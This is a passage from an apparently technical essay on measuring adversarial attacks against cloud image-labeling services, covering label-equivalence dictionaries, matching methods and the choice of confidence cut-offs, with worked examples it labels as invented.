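### The case for top-k

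Top-k accuracy has the advantage of being easy to compute. The tester needs only the existing labels and a few lines of code. By contrast, the review by Shankar and colleagues took three people three months, and their guide to telling the classes apart ran to 400 pages. Some individual decisions also take a lot of work. To decide whether one yellow car was a taxi, the panel in the study by Vasudevan and colleagues identified the city from a bridge in the background and then searched for pictures of that city's taxis.

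Top-k is also reproducible, since two testers with the same responses, labels and k will get the same number. Nobody decides which labels count after seeing the results, so a tester cannot make an attack look stronger by being strict, whether deliberately or not. Relabeling projects disagree widely, which suggests that this bias is a serious concern.

Top-k accuracy may also be good enough for ranking models, and top-1 usually identifies the better of two. Shankar and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on the full set of labels, and that the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* found that, among 962 models, those with higher top-1 accuracy also made a smaller proportion of severe errors.

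I̶t is less clear that this carries over to attacks.

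## Matching the service's labels to the benchmark's classes

A tester can list which of the service's labels count as correct for each class in the test set. A response is then correct if it includes any of those labels with a high enough score, whatever the label's rank. This check is easy to program, but deciding which labels belong on each list takes judgment.

### Kinds of mismatch

The table adds two kinds of mismatch to those that Mao and colleagues describe, and lists translations separately from other aliases.

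| Mismatch | Test-set class | Returned label |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower label (subclass) | Weapon | Gun, Knife |
| Broader label (superclass) | Baseball | Sports |
| Alias | Keyboard | Computer keyboard |
| Other language | Microphone | 麦克风 |
| Part, whole or context | Engine | Car, Van |
| No equivalent | Zero, if Amazon has no label for it | Text, Number, Symbol |

Aliases and translations are the easiest mismatches to resolve. Aliases occur even within ImageNet, which has separate classes for "notebook computer" and "laptop". Kisel and colleagues treat such pairs as interchangeable when they score a model.

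Accepting labels narrower than the class is mostly safe, since every gun is a weapon. But if the list for "weapon" includes both "gun" and "knife", an attack that makes the service call a gun a knife will count as a failure. That is correct if the customer screens luggage for weapons of any kind, but not if the customer needs to know which weapon it is.

A broader label is true but less informative. "Sports" fits a baseball, and it fits a tennis racket equally well.

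Labels for parts, wholes and context are the hardest to match, because whether they are correct depends on the image. "Car" is a fair label for a photograph of an engine if the rest of the car is visible, but a mistake if the engine is on a workbench. A list of accepted labels for the whole class can't distinguish these cases.

If the service has no equivalent label for a class, the tester should probably drop the class. Sometimes the benchmark lacks the class instead. *The ISTI Rapid Response on Exploring Cloud Computing 2018* (2019) used drawings of bicycles to compare Amazon Rekognition with Inception, an ImageNet model that has no "bicycle" class. It therefore accepted "mountain bike", "tandem bike", "tricycle" and "unicycle" from Inception, and counted Amazon as wrong only if none of its labels was bicycle-like. Both rules are sensible but lenient. The first counts Inception as correct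 even if it labeled a bicycle "unicycle", and the second lets Amazon match with any of several labels per drawing, when Inception had only its top one.

### Building an equivalence dictionary

Mao and colleagues build their equivalence dictionary, the list of accepted labels for each class, in these steps:

1. Send the unaltered images of one class to one service.
2. Collect every label in the responses.
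3. Select the labels that are relevant to the class, by hand.
4. Repeat this for each of the other classes.
5. Start again for the next service.

M_c is the set of accepted labels for class c. A response matches class c if it contains at least one label from M_c with confidence above the cut-off σ. An altered image counts as misclassified if the response does not match its original class, c_o, and as matched if the response matches its target class, c_t.

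This procedure works without the service's full vocabulary, which Google doesn't publish, and every label on the list is one the service really uses. The drawback is the labor of making a separate list for each class on each service. Mao and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes and four services, which means 40 lists. Covering all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge on those services would take 4,000.

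The full dictionaries are in the paper's code repository, and Mao and colleagues show parts of two entries in their slides:

- **Engine:** Motor, Motorcycle, Engine, Van, Car, Race Car
- **Baseball:** Baseball Glove, Baseball, Baseball Bat, Team Sport, Athlete

Only "Engine" and "Motor" name the engine itself, and the other four labels name vehicles that contain one. In the second entry, a glove and a bat often appear next to a baseball, "Team Sport" is an activity and "Athlete" is a person. The slides call the labels in an entry equivalent, but most of these are just labels that a service tends to return for such pictures.

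This makes some attacks look less successful than they are. Suppose an attack on a picture of an engine removes "Engine" and "Motor" from the response but leaves "Car". Under this dictionary the attack counts as a failure, even if the service no longer detects an engine.

### How errors in the dictionary bias the results

Mao and colleagues describe the effect of an imperfect dictionary in their Proposition 1. Let D be the set of all acceptable labels for a class, and M the set the tester wrote down.

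- If M omits some acceptable labels and contains no wrong ones, the measured misclassification rate is too high and the matching rate is too low.
- If M contains every acceptable label and some wrong ones too, the misclassification rate is too low and the matching rate is too high.

They call the proof straightforward and do not write it out. It relies on one accepted label being enough for a match, so removing labels from a list can turn a match into a non-match but never the reverse.

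Suppose M is a subset of D. Any response that contains a label from M also contains a label from D, so every match under M is also a match under D. The number of matches under M therefore can't exceed the true number. Fewer matches mean more images counted as misclassified for the original class and a lower matching rate for the target class. Swapping M and D in the argument proves the other half.

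The proposition needs two small corrections. First, a wrong list does not always change the rates. If every response with "Motor" also has "Engine", omitting "Motor" from the list leaves the rates unchanged. So "too high" should be "too high or correct", and "too low" should be "too low or correct".

Second, the paper states that the bias falls to zero as the set of acceptable labels missing from M shrinks to nothing. This is true only of the bias from omissions. A list of every label in the service's vocabulary would omit nothing, but any response with a label above the cut-off would then match every class. The misclassification rate would be close to zero and the matching rate close to 100%, regardless of the attack's effect.

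#### Mixed errors

Real lists probably omit some acceptable labels and include some wrong ones, a case the proposition doesn't cover. The bias can then be positive or negative.

Suppose a tester alters 100 pictures of baseballs and checks the returned labels against a list of labels that count as correct. The list omits "Ball", which is the only acceptable label in eight of the responses, so the tester wrongly counts those eight images as misclassified. The list also includes "Athlete", which is the only listed label in five other responses, so the tester wrongly counts those five as still correct. The measured success rate of the attack is therefore three percentage points too high. If the two numbers were reversed, it would be three points too low. If both were eight, the rate would be correct even though the tester had misjudged 16 images.

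The same uncertainty arises if some lists are too broad and others are too narrow. A list for "baseball" that is too broad lowers the misclassification rate for baseball pictures, and a list for "engine" that is too narrow raises it for engine pictures. The average over both classes could be too high or too low.

### Where the procedure can fail

#### Labels that appear only after the attack

The dictionary contains only labels that the service returned for unaltered images. According to the slides, these were the 200 seed images, 20 per class, from which the researchers made 36,000 altered images. For one of the altered images, the service could easily return an acceptable label that it never returned for any seed.

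In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) altered a street photograph until Google Cloud Vision stopped returning "Pedestrian". The paper lists seven labels for each version of the image, and four of the labels for the altered version don't appear for the original: City Car, Family Car, Compact Car and Fun. A list of labels for "car" built from the original response alone would lack the first three, so a tester using it would count a car labeled only "Compact Car" as misclassified.

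Mao and colleagues write that their method misses very few acceptable labels, but they give no measurement. One way to measure this is to build the lists from half of the unaltered images and count the acceptable labels in the other half that are missing from the lists. This test would not cover labels that only altered images produce.

A better remedy is to also collect labels from the service's responses to altered images. The person who matches labels to classes should see only the label and the class, not whether the image was altered or by which attack. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, reject labels that make an attack look weak.

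#### Broad labels that survive the attack

If the list for "baseball" includes "Sports", an attack that removes "Sphere" and "Baseball" from Amazon's response but leaves "Sports" counts as a failure, even if the service now returns "Tennis". This is a particular problem with Amazon because it returns the ancestors of each label, so a wrong label from the same branch of the hierarchy is returned with the accepted broad label.

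Errors of this kind are probably common, since adversarial examples often push a model towards a class close to the right one. Ozbulak (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied adversarial examples that transferred from one ImageNet model to another. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was one of the top five classes predicted for the unaltered image. In untargeted attacks, many of the wrong classes were also similar in meaning to the correct one. Many of these errors would count as correct answers under a broad dictionary but not under a narrow one.

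#### Labels shared by two classes

Suppose the lists for "baseball" and "basketball" both include "Team Sport". An unaltered picture of a baseball that gets this label already matches "basketball". If the surrogate assigns "basketball" to the altered version, the tester will record a successful targeted attack even if the service's response hasn't changed.

Mao and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing ten classes that they describe as independent. Some risk remains because the label "Athlete" could match a picture from any class that often shows people playing sport.

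*SANEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares detected objects with expected ones, uses one-to-one matching to avoid a similar problem. Each detected label can match at most one expected object, and vice versa, so that a stool is not counted as a bench or a cup as a mug. For a cloud test, removing shared labels from the target classes' lists would be enough. The tester can also compare each list with the labels returned for unaltered images of other classes and look for labels that match too often.

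### Whether the remaining bias matters

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their lists include labels that are too broad, such as "sports" for baseball, and call this "potentially destructive" to their evaluation. They argue that the bias should have little effect on their conclusions because the matching rates were all small and most of the misclassification rates were significant.

This is a good reply for the misclassification rate. Broad lists make the measured rate too low, so if omissions are rare, the true rate is at least as high. The finding that altered images can cause these services to make errors therefore still holds.

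The reply is weaker for the matching rate, which broad lists make too high. The average rate was between 3% and 10%, depending on the service. The true rate is probably no higher than that, but it could be close to zero, since a few spurious matches from labels such as "Car" and "Athlete" could produce a rate of 3% by themselves. Yet the paper concludes that targeted transfer attacks work on real services, contrary to what Liu and colleagues found in 2016.

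Comparisons between services are even less reliable. The average misclassification rate was about 7% for Amazon and 23% for Google. Part of this difference could be due to Amazon's ancestor labels, which may have given it longer lists with more broad labels, all of which an attack has to remove. Mao and colleagues rank the services but discourage readers from comparing them on this basis, partly because they made the lists by hand.

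Comparisons between attacks on the same service are safer because each attack is scored with the same dictionary. But a broad dictionary still penalizes an attack that removes only specific labels more than it penalizes an attack that removes all labels.

A deeper problem with Proposition 1 is that it assumes a definite set of acceptable labels exists. The paper's main text uses "sports" as an example of how a service might express the class "baseball", but the appendix uses it as an example of a label that should not be on the list. Either view is defensible, depending on what the customer needs.

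### Automatic matching

Hand-made lists are slow to produce and depend on who makes them, so researchers have tried several ways of matching labels automatically.

The simplest method is to search the labels for a word. In another test on Google, Brunner and colleagues altered a photograph of a person until the top label contained "bear". This covers "grizzly bear" and "brown bear" without a list of accepted labels, but it would also accept "beard", which is a risk with photographs of people. They also required that "face", "facial expression", "skin" and "person" not appear in any label, which makes that mistake less likely.

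#### Distance in WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy. As *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018) explains, each of the 1,000 ImageNet challenge classes is a WordNet synset, so the tester only has to find the right synset for each of the service's labels.

Matching labels to classes is difficult because many words have several meanings. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) started with the most frequent meaning of each class name, but had to correct 18 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 by hand. One was "ray", which WordNet lists first as a beam of light, although the pictures show a fish. *Visual Genome* (2016), a dataset with free-form labels, also started with the most frequent meaning, then added rules for the 30 most common failures and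 had crowd workers check each result against four alternatives.

Once both terms are in the hierarchy, the tester can measure how close they are. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, used Wu-Palmer similarity, which is twice the depth of the two terms' closest shared ancestor divided by the sum of the terms' own depths. They counted a changed label as a successful attack only if its similarity to the old one was below a threshold of 0.7.

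Their aim was to measure how severe an error is, and the method suits that purpose. It is less suitable for deciding whether a label is correct. Take a class at depth 10:

- Its parent, at depth 9, has a similarity of 18/19, or 0.95.
- Its grandparent, at depth 8, has a similarity of 16/18, or 0.89.
- A sibling, also at depth 10, has a similarity of 18/20, or 0.90.

The sibling is wrong and the grandparent is correct but vague, yet the sibling scores higher, so no threshold can accept the grandparent and reject the sibling. At a threshold of 0.7, even a class at the same depth whose closest shared ancestor is three levels up would not count as an error.

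WordNet distance also doesn't account for which things tend to appear in the same picture. In one example, an attack changed "mixing bowl" to "eggnog". A drink and a bowl are different kinds of thing, but pictures of eggnog always show a bowl-like container, so the mistake is visually small.

*Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses two numbers to compare the path from the top of a hierarchy to the predicted label with the path to the correct label. Hierarchical precision is the share of the predicted path that is also on the correct path. Hierarchical recall is the share of the correct path that is also on the predicted path.

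If a model calls a train "a mode of transport", precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.75. If it calls Stirling Castle "Château de Ranrouët", both are 0.83. The harmonic mean, the usual way to combine precision and recall, is nearly the same for both answers, at 0.86 for the vague one and 0.83 for the wrong castle.

The two numbers are more useful when kept separate. Precision is exactly 1 only if the label is the class itself or something broader, and recall is exactly 1 only if the label is the class itself or something narrower. A tester can therefore use them to find broader and narrower labels automatically and reject siblings, as long as the hierarchy is correct.

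#### Vendors' own data

Amazon's parent labels and aliases can partly replace WordNet for this matching, and they follow the service's own vocabulary. But Azure's tags have no hierarchy, so the method doesn't work for every service. Amazon's parent labels also only identify which labels are broad, and don't determine whether a broad label should count.

Google's identifiers, which are the same in every language, should distinguish labels that share a name, such as "ray" the fish and "ray" the beam of light. The 2018 paper on linking ImageNet to Wikidata, a public database of entities, could help match ImageNet classes to these identifiers. Many Wikidata entries record an identifier in the same "/m/" format that Google uses, so a tester could go from an ImageNet class to its Wikidata entry and then to Google's label.

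This handles aliases, translations and ambiguous words, but "baseball" and "sports" still have different identifiers. Wikidata records which things are subclasses of others, but its links don't form a simple tree. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues had to make a tree from them by keeping only the longest path to each entry and removing abstract classes that created loops.

#### Text embeddings

An embedding represents a word or phrase as a list of numbers, so that terms used in similar ways get similar numbers. Kubany, Ben Ishay and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning APIs for Image Multi-Label Classification*, used embeddings to compare 13 image-labeling systems, including Google's and Microsoft's. They accepted a label if the cosine similarity between its embedding and a correct label's was above 0.4, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. "Vehicle"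 and "car" scored 0.78.

In one street scene, the correct labels included car, street, man, bike and parking meter. Clarifai returned city, vehicle, people, road and street. Exact matching counted only "street". Matching with embeddings also counted "vehicle", but not "road" or "people".

For the same picture, the ImageNet model MobileNet-v2 returned parking meter, rickshaw, police van, taxi and crutch. The embedding rule counted three of these five labels as correct, so it accepted at least one that most people would call wrong or doubtful, yet it rejected "road" for a street.

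Some labels had no embedding. Among Google's top five labels, 10% lacked one on one dataset and 15.4% on the other. For Wolfram's service, the figures were 42.3% and 23.8%. A label without an embedding can't match anything, so a tester would count it as an error.

The choice of matching rule also changed which systems looked best. Exact matching put Microsoft, Imagga and IBM ahead, while matching by embeddings added three models trained only on ImageNet to the top group.

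Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested more directly whether text similarity follows a hierarchy. They drew 100,000 pairs of terms from each of two taxonomies and compared the pairs' similarity scores with their hierarchical precision. They did a similar test for recall. On the more general taxonomy, built from Wikidata, no measure had a rank correlation above 0.35, where 1 means the two orders are identical. The best measure compared the label with a picture instead of another label.

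Embeddings work better than exact matching for some purposes. Kisel and colleagues let chat models describe ImageNet pictures freely and assigned each answer to the class with the nearest embedding. For half the models they compared, this gave higher accuracy than showing the model the full list of classes. They attribute the poor results of earlier free-description tests to string matching.

Matching an answer to the nearest class always gives a class, even if the answer fits none of them. When the model Qwen3-VL was given the class list but answered with something not on it, the nearest class was correct in only 38.75% of cases. Some of those answers were presumably wrong before matching, so the matching didn't cause all the errors.

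All these methods are better for suggesting labels than for deciding whether a label matches a class. A tester could use WordNet and embeddings to find candidates that a person might overlook, then have people decide which ones to accept.

### Two dictionaries and two annotators

Reasonable people disagree about labels such as "sports", so a tester should make two dictionaries for each service. The strict one contains only indisputable labels: the class itself, its aliases and translations, and narrower labels. The lenient one adds broader labels, parts, wholes and context.

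If the strict list contains no wrong labels and the lenient list omits no acceptable ones, then by Proposition 1 the true misclassification rate lies between the two results, with the lenient result as the lower bound. The true matching rate also lies between them, but with the strict result as the lower bound.

The table gives an invented example with 100 altered pictures of baseballs.

| Accepted labels left in the response | Images | Strict | Lenient |
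|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 60 | Correct | Correct |
| Only Sports, Team Sport or Baseball Glove | 25 | Misclassified | Correct |
| None of these | 15 | Misclassified | Misclassified |

The misclassification rate is 40% with the strict dictionary and 15% with the lenient one. Suppose the target class is "engine" for every image. Three responses contain "Engine" or "Motor", and another five contain only "Car" or "Van". The matching rate is then 3% with the strict dictionary and 8% with the lenient one.

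The choice of dictionary can also change which attack looks stronger. A second attack on the same pictures might leave "Baseball" in 68 responses, only the broader labels in eight, and none of these labels in 24. Its misclassification rate would be 32% with the strict dictionary and 24% with the lenient one. The first attack has a higher rate than this with the strict dictionary but a lower one with the lenient dictionary. A tester who published only one of these results would give readers false confidence in the ranking.

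A single graded score would not solve this, because the same average can describe very different outcomes for a security test. *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) describes one such scale, on which a synonym scores 1.0, a broader or narrower term 0.8 and anything else 0. An average of 0.8 could mean that the service gave a broader term for every image, or that it was exactly right on 80% of them and completely wrong on the rest.

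#### Measuring agreement

For each class and each service, two people should judge every label independently. They can sort the labels into three groups: those that mean the same as the class or something narrower; those that mean something broader or name a part of the object, a whole it belongs to, or its context; and those that are unrelated. The strict dictionary then contains the labels that both people put in the first group. The lenient dictionary contains the labels that at least one person put in the first or second group.

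The tester should report how often the annotators agreed before they discussed their differences. The percentage of all labels on which they agree can mislead, because most of the labels in a response are obviously unrelated to the class. Suppose two annotators judge 400 labels for the strict dictionary. One accepts 60 and the other accepts 50, including 40 that both accept. They agree on 370 of the 400 labels, or 92.5%, but on only 57% of the 70 labels that at least one of them accepted.

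Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person accepts a label. Here p_e is 0.15 × 0.125 + 0.85 × 0.875, or about 0.76, and kappa is 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Even careful annotators sometimes revise their labels. After trained annotators had relabeled part of ImageNet, Kisel and colleagues asked them to review images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, without telling them where each answer came from. For about half of the disputed images with a single label, the annotators replaced that label with GPT-4o's answer or added GPT-4o's answer to it. These images were chosen for being difficult, so the error rate over all images was much lower, but disputed labels are also where a strict dictionary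 and a lenient one differ.

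## Choosing the confidence cut-off

A dictionary determines which labels count as correct, but the tester must also decide how high a label's score has to be for the label to count. If every returned label counted, an attack that left the correct label at only 0.03 would be recorded as a failure, as it could be with a large k. The matching rate has the same problem, since a targeted attack would count as successful even if the target class scored only 0.03.

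A cut-off that is too high causes the opposite error. In the keyboard example from Mao and colleagues, "computer keyboard" scored 89%, just below "cat". A cut-off of 90% leaves only "cat", so the tester would record a misclassification on an image that nobody had attacked.

Raising the cut-off, σ, can only remove labels from a response. The matching rate and the accuracy on unaltered images therefore fall or stay the same as σ rises, while the misclassification rate rises or stays the same. A tester can make an untargeted attack look strong by choosing a high σ.

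### The rule and the chosen values

Mao and colleagues chose a separate cut-off, σ, for each service to remove as many low-scored labels as possible without significantly reducing accuracy on unaltered images. They measured that accuracy at a range of cut-offs and settled on 50% for Amazon and Google and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu.

Mao and colleagues' accuracy curves show that the cut-off, σ, strongly affects accuracy and that the effect differs by service. Alibaba and Baidu give many of their labels low scores, so a cut-off of 50% would presumably have discarded many correct answers. Mao and colleagues describe the four services' accuracies on unaltered images as similar.

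The rule uses only unaltered images, so nobody can adjust σ to make a particular attack look better. But the researchers don't define a "significant" fall in accuracy. According to their slides, they measured accuracy on the 200 seed images, so a fall of two percentage points would be four images.

The rule also tends to put σ just below the scores of some correct labels. If a correct label scores 35% on the unaltered image and σ is 34%, an attack needs to lower the score by only one point to succeed, and random noise might lower it that much too.

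The choice of cut-off also depends on the dictionary. Amazon's response to the picture of a baseball had Sports at 91.7% and Baseball at 78.9%. If the list for "baseball" includes "Sports", the response still matches at a cut-off of 90%, but with a strict list it matches only up to 78.9%. A lenient dictionary can therefore lead the tester to choose a higher σ. Testers who use two dictionaries should measure accuracy separately for each.

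### A worked example

The table gives invented scores, in percent, for ten images. Each score is the highest for any accepted label of a class. Every image has a score for its original class, and after each of two attacks it also has a score for the target class.

| Image | Unaltered, original class | Attack A, original class | Attack A, target class | Attack B, original class | Attack B, target class |
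|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 62 | 5 | 95 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 48 | 34 | 4 | 83 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 22 | 91 | 4 |
| 4 | 90 | 41 | 18 | 3 | 76 |
| 5 | 88 | 38 | 26 | 86 | 1 |
| 6 | 84 | 35 | 14 | 2 | 58 |
| 7 | 79 | 33 | 12 | 77 | 3 |
| 8 | 72 | 28 | 41 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 64 | 8 | 16 | 61 | 2 |
| 10 | 35 | 15 | 3 | 32 | 6 |

Attack A substantially lowers the correct label's score on every image. Attack B lowers it almost to zero on four images and barely changes it on the other six. The next table counts the results at four cut-offs.

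| σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Misclassification rate, A | Misclassification rate, B | Matching rate, A | Matching rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 70% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 20% |

B is the stronger untargeted attack at a cut-off of 30%, but at 50% A's misclassification rate is almost twice B's. The order also reverses for targeted attacks, where A has the higher matching rate at 10% and B has the higher rate from 30% upwards.

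Two testers could both claim to follow Mao and colleagues' rule and still disagree about which attack is stronger. Of these four cut-offs, a tester who accepts no fall in accuracy on unaltered images would choose 30% and conclude that B is the stronger untargeted attack. One who accepts a fall of ten points would choose 50% and conclude the opposite.

The misclassification rate at cut-off σ, written F(σ), is the share of altered images whose highest-scoring accepted label has a score of σ or less. F is therefore the cumulative distribution of those scores. Attack A is at least as strong as attack B at every cut-off only if F_A(σ) ≥ F_B(σ) for all σ. In this example the curves cross, because B's rate is higher at cut-offs up to 34% and A's is higher from 38%.

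### Cut-offs that the service has already applied

The 50% cut-off for Amazon may have removed nothing, since AWS documents a default minimum of 55%.

The paper does not state which minimum Mao and colleagues requested. They published their code and results, so a reader can check the request or look for Amazon scores below 55%. The choice of 50% is weak evidence that they lowered the minimum. With the default setting, every cut-off below 55% would give the same accuracy, and a rule of removing as many labels as possible would give no reason to stop at 50%. But they may have preferred a round number.

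Google's service may have had a similar minimum. *On Success and Simplicity* (2020), a study of transfer attacks, reports that Google returned only labels scoring at least 50%, and no more than ten of them. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) and *LFAA* (2023) also report the 50% minimum. Google's documentation gives no such figure, but the lowest-scoring label in the response to the altered skiers, "Glacial Landform", scored exactly 50%.

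If both minimums applied, Mao and colleagues' cut-off removed almost no labels on two of their four services. It would have removed a Google label scored at exactly 50%, because they count only scores above σ. Google's minimum would also help explain why its scores, like Amazon's, seemed mostly high.

*On Success and Simplicity* sets no cut-off of its own and counts any returned label, on the grounds that all of them have relatively high scores. This is reasonable for Google alone, but the same method on Baidu would count labels with a score of 0.028.

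*Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (2022) lists the output of five recognition services and toolkits. Three return everything above a threshold, while the other two return the top five matches, either by default or as a maximum. Before choosing the cut-off σ, a tester should find the lowest score in the saved responses for each service. If hundreds of responses contain no score below 50%, the service has probably applied a minimum, and the tester can't use those responses to evaluate lower cut-offs.

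### Equal scores do not mean equal probabilities

A score of 50% does not mean the same thing on every service, so using the same cut-off for all of them is not necessarily fairer. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) sent the same images to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and anonymized the services in their results. All three ranked "food" first for one picture, with scores of 94.93%, 84.32% and 41.39%. A 50% cut-off would have discarded the third service's top label and counted the service as failing to recognize food.

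A high score doesn't guarantee a sensible label. Given an image consisting of a single white pixel, one of the services returned labels including "microwave oven", "text", "sky", "white" and "black", with scores from 51% to 95%, so all of these would pass a 50% cut-off.

*On Success and Simplicity* concludes that Google's score is not a probability, because the scores do not sum to one. But if a service scores each label separately, each score could still be an accurate probability. Microsoft describes Azure's confidence value as an estimate of how likely a tag is.

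Such estimates are accurate if the model is well calibrated, meaning that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), which tests models that process images and text, gives this standard definition.

To measure calibration, a tester can group the labels from unaltered images by score and have people judge how many in each group are correct. Suppose two services each return 200 labels scoring between 70% and 80%. If 150 of the first service's labels are correct and 110 of the second's, a label scoring about 75% has a 75% chance of being correct on the first service and a 55% chance on the second. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gap between score and accuracy across all groups, weighted by the number of labels in each.

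Calibration would let a tester choose cut-offs that mean the same thing across services, such as the score at which half of a service's labels are correct. Mao and colleagues' rule is instead meant to keep correct answers. They do not report how often a Baidu label scoring 10% is right, so their cut-offs of 10% and 50% may be equally strict or differ greatly in strictness.

Even a perfectly calibrated service could be badly wrong about altered images, because the tester measured its calibration on unaltered ones. For example, Google gave "dog" a score of 91% on an altered picture of skiers. Calibration helps to set the cut-off, but the scores on adversarial examples still can't be read as probabilities.

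### How developers choose thresholds

Companies that use these services also have to choose a confidence threshold. Microsoft recommends that they test on their own data by collecting images that people have tagged, comparing the tags with the service's output, and adjusting the threshold until the balance of precision and recall suits the application. Precision is the share of returned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the service returns.

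Microsoft gives two examples. The developer of a photo-sharing app might prefer high precision, because wrong tags spoil search results. An insurer processing claims might prefer high recall, to avoid missing anything relevant, and have a person remove the errors.

The same attack would affect these two customers differently, so no single σ describes the risk to both. If the app has a threshold of 60%, lowering the score for "dog" from 90% to 40% could remove a picture from its search results. The insurer, with a threshold of 10%, would still see the label.

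*Threshy* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for choosing thresholds for services of this kind. It quotes the warning in Google's machine learning course that 0.5 is not always right and that thresholds are "values that you must tune".

They illustrate the point with two spam filters. One scores most legitimate emails around 0.12, and the other scores them around 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 would work for the first filter but would make the second treat most legitimate email as spam.

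The tool works in these steps:

1. The developer runs a set of labeled images through the service and uploads a file of true labels, predicted labels and scores.
2. The developer tries out a single threshold for all labels and sees how the numbers of correct, false and missed labels change.
3. The developer can enter the cost of each kind of error.
4. An optimization algorithm proposes a threshold for each label.
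5. The developer adjusts these and exports them to the application.

The consequences of each kind of error matter when choosing a cut-off because they are rarely equally bad. In the researchers' example of a tomato-picking robot, missing a ripe tomato does little harm because the robot will pass again that week, but an unripe one can't be sold once picked. The paper describes the tool but doesn't test whether it leads to better thresholds. The researchers planned to evaluate it with practitioners later.

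Other researchers tune thresholds to each dataset. *Efficient Online ML API Selection for Multi-Label Classification Tasks* (2021) combines labels from two services by taking a weighted sum of their scores, then drops labels below a threshold. In its example, one service gives "person" a score of 0.8 and the other does not return it. The first service has a weight of 0.3, so the combined score is 0.24, which is below the threshold of 0.25. The weight and threshold are the ones that work best on each dataset, so neither value is meaningful outside it.

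*Improving Pairwise Ranking for Multi-label Image Classification* (2017) criticizes both top-k and a single global threshold for ignoring the image's content. It proposes a model that estimates a threshold for each class from the image. Such thresholds are unsuitable for measuring attacks because altering the image could also change them. A tester could not tell whether a label disappeared because its score fell or because its threshold rose.

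Fixed thresholds for each class, set on unaltered images, would avoid that problem, but they need more data than most attack tests have. Mao and colleagues had 20 seed images for each of ten classes, so separate thresholds on four services would mean setting 40 thresholds from 20 images each. A single threshold σ per service is cruder but less likely to overfit a small sample.

### Whether the cut-off affects only comparisons between services

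Mao and colleagues accept that their choice of σ affects how the services compare. They argue that it does not affect their other conclusions, such as which attack algorithms work best, because they assume those factors are independent of the target model.

This would be true if changing a service's σ added the same number of percentage points to every attack's success rate. Their linear regression has a separate constant for each service, which would absorb such a change. But in the worked example, raising σ from 30% to 50% on the same service adds 60 points to A's misclassification rate and only 10 to B's. Whether the defense holds therefore depends on the data.

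Their results give it some support. One version of the regression includes the service, the attack algorithm and how the surrogate was trained, but no interaction terms that would let the attacks' relative success differ between services. It explains about 90% of the variation in misclassification rates. The fit would probably have been worse if the attacks had ranked very differently on services with cut-offs of 10% and 50%. For matching rates it explains only about 59%, so the attacks' relative success may have differed more between services, though noise in these small rates could also explain the weaker fit.

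Another of their experiments counts against the assumption. They altered images with random changes of the maximum permitted size, and the misclassification rate was 16.5% on Amazon and 25.4% on Alibaba. In the main experiments, the averages were nearly equal, at 7.1% and 6.4%. The rate with random changes was therefore about 9 points higher on Amazon and 19 points higher on Alibaba. The different cut-offs may have contributed to the gap between these increases, or the models may have different weaknesses.

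Anyone with the saved responses can test this defense directly by recalculating the rates at several cut-offs and checking whether the order of the attacks changes. The test could cover almost the whole range of scores for Alibaba and Baidu, but it may have to start at 55% for Amazon and 50% for Google.

Mao and colleagues also argue that σ does not need to suit other datasets, because they chose it on the same data they tested. They are right, and they advise anyone who uses other classes to search for new cut-offs. The values 50% and 10% are therefore not standards for later papers to copy.

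Their last argument is that customers who apply a cut-off would probably choose a similar one, since they too want few labels and good accuracy. Some would, but Microsoft's insurer wouldn't. Others may never set a cut-off. In 2019, Cummaudo and colleagues left the three services at their default thresholds to reflect how real applications might use them. For a customer who accepts every label Baidu returns, a misclassification rate measured at σ = 10% is either correct or too high.

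### Reporting a curve

Testers should report the misclassification rate, the matching rate and the accuracy on unaltered images over the whole range of the cut-off σ, in steps of perhaps five percentage points. Readers can then find the results for the cut-off they use and see whether the ranking of two attacks changes with σ.

Research on when a model should decline to answer provides a precedent. *TimeSpot* (2026), a test of how well models infer time and place from images, withholds every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, then calculates the share of answers that remain and their error rate. It repeats this for all thresholds and summarizes the resulting curve by the area under it.

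The area under the misclassification curve is less useful for comparing attacks. For σ from 0 to 100%, this area, as a share of the whole plot, is 100% minus the average score of the best accepted label. In the worked example it is 64.7% for A and 54.3% for B, which makes A look stronger even though B is ahead at every cut-off up to 34%.

To compare services, the tester can plot each service's misclassification rate against its accuracy on unaltered images, with one point for each cut-off σ, and then compare the misclassification rates at equal accuracy. Rescaling a service's scores doesn't change its curve as long as the scores stay in the same order, so the comparison works even if one company's 40% is equivalent to another's 90%.

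A paper will usually still need one headline figure. The tester should first decide how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable, such as one percentage point, and then choose the σ for that figure using unaltered images that are not part of the attack test. If a slightly higher or lower σ would change the conclusion, the tester should report that with the headline figure.

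## Counting successes against a clean baseline

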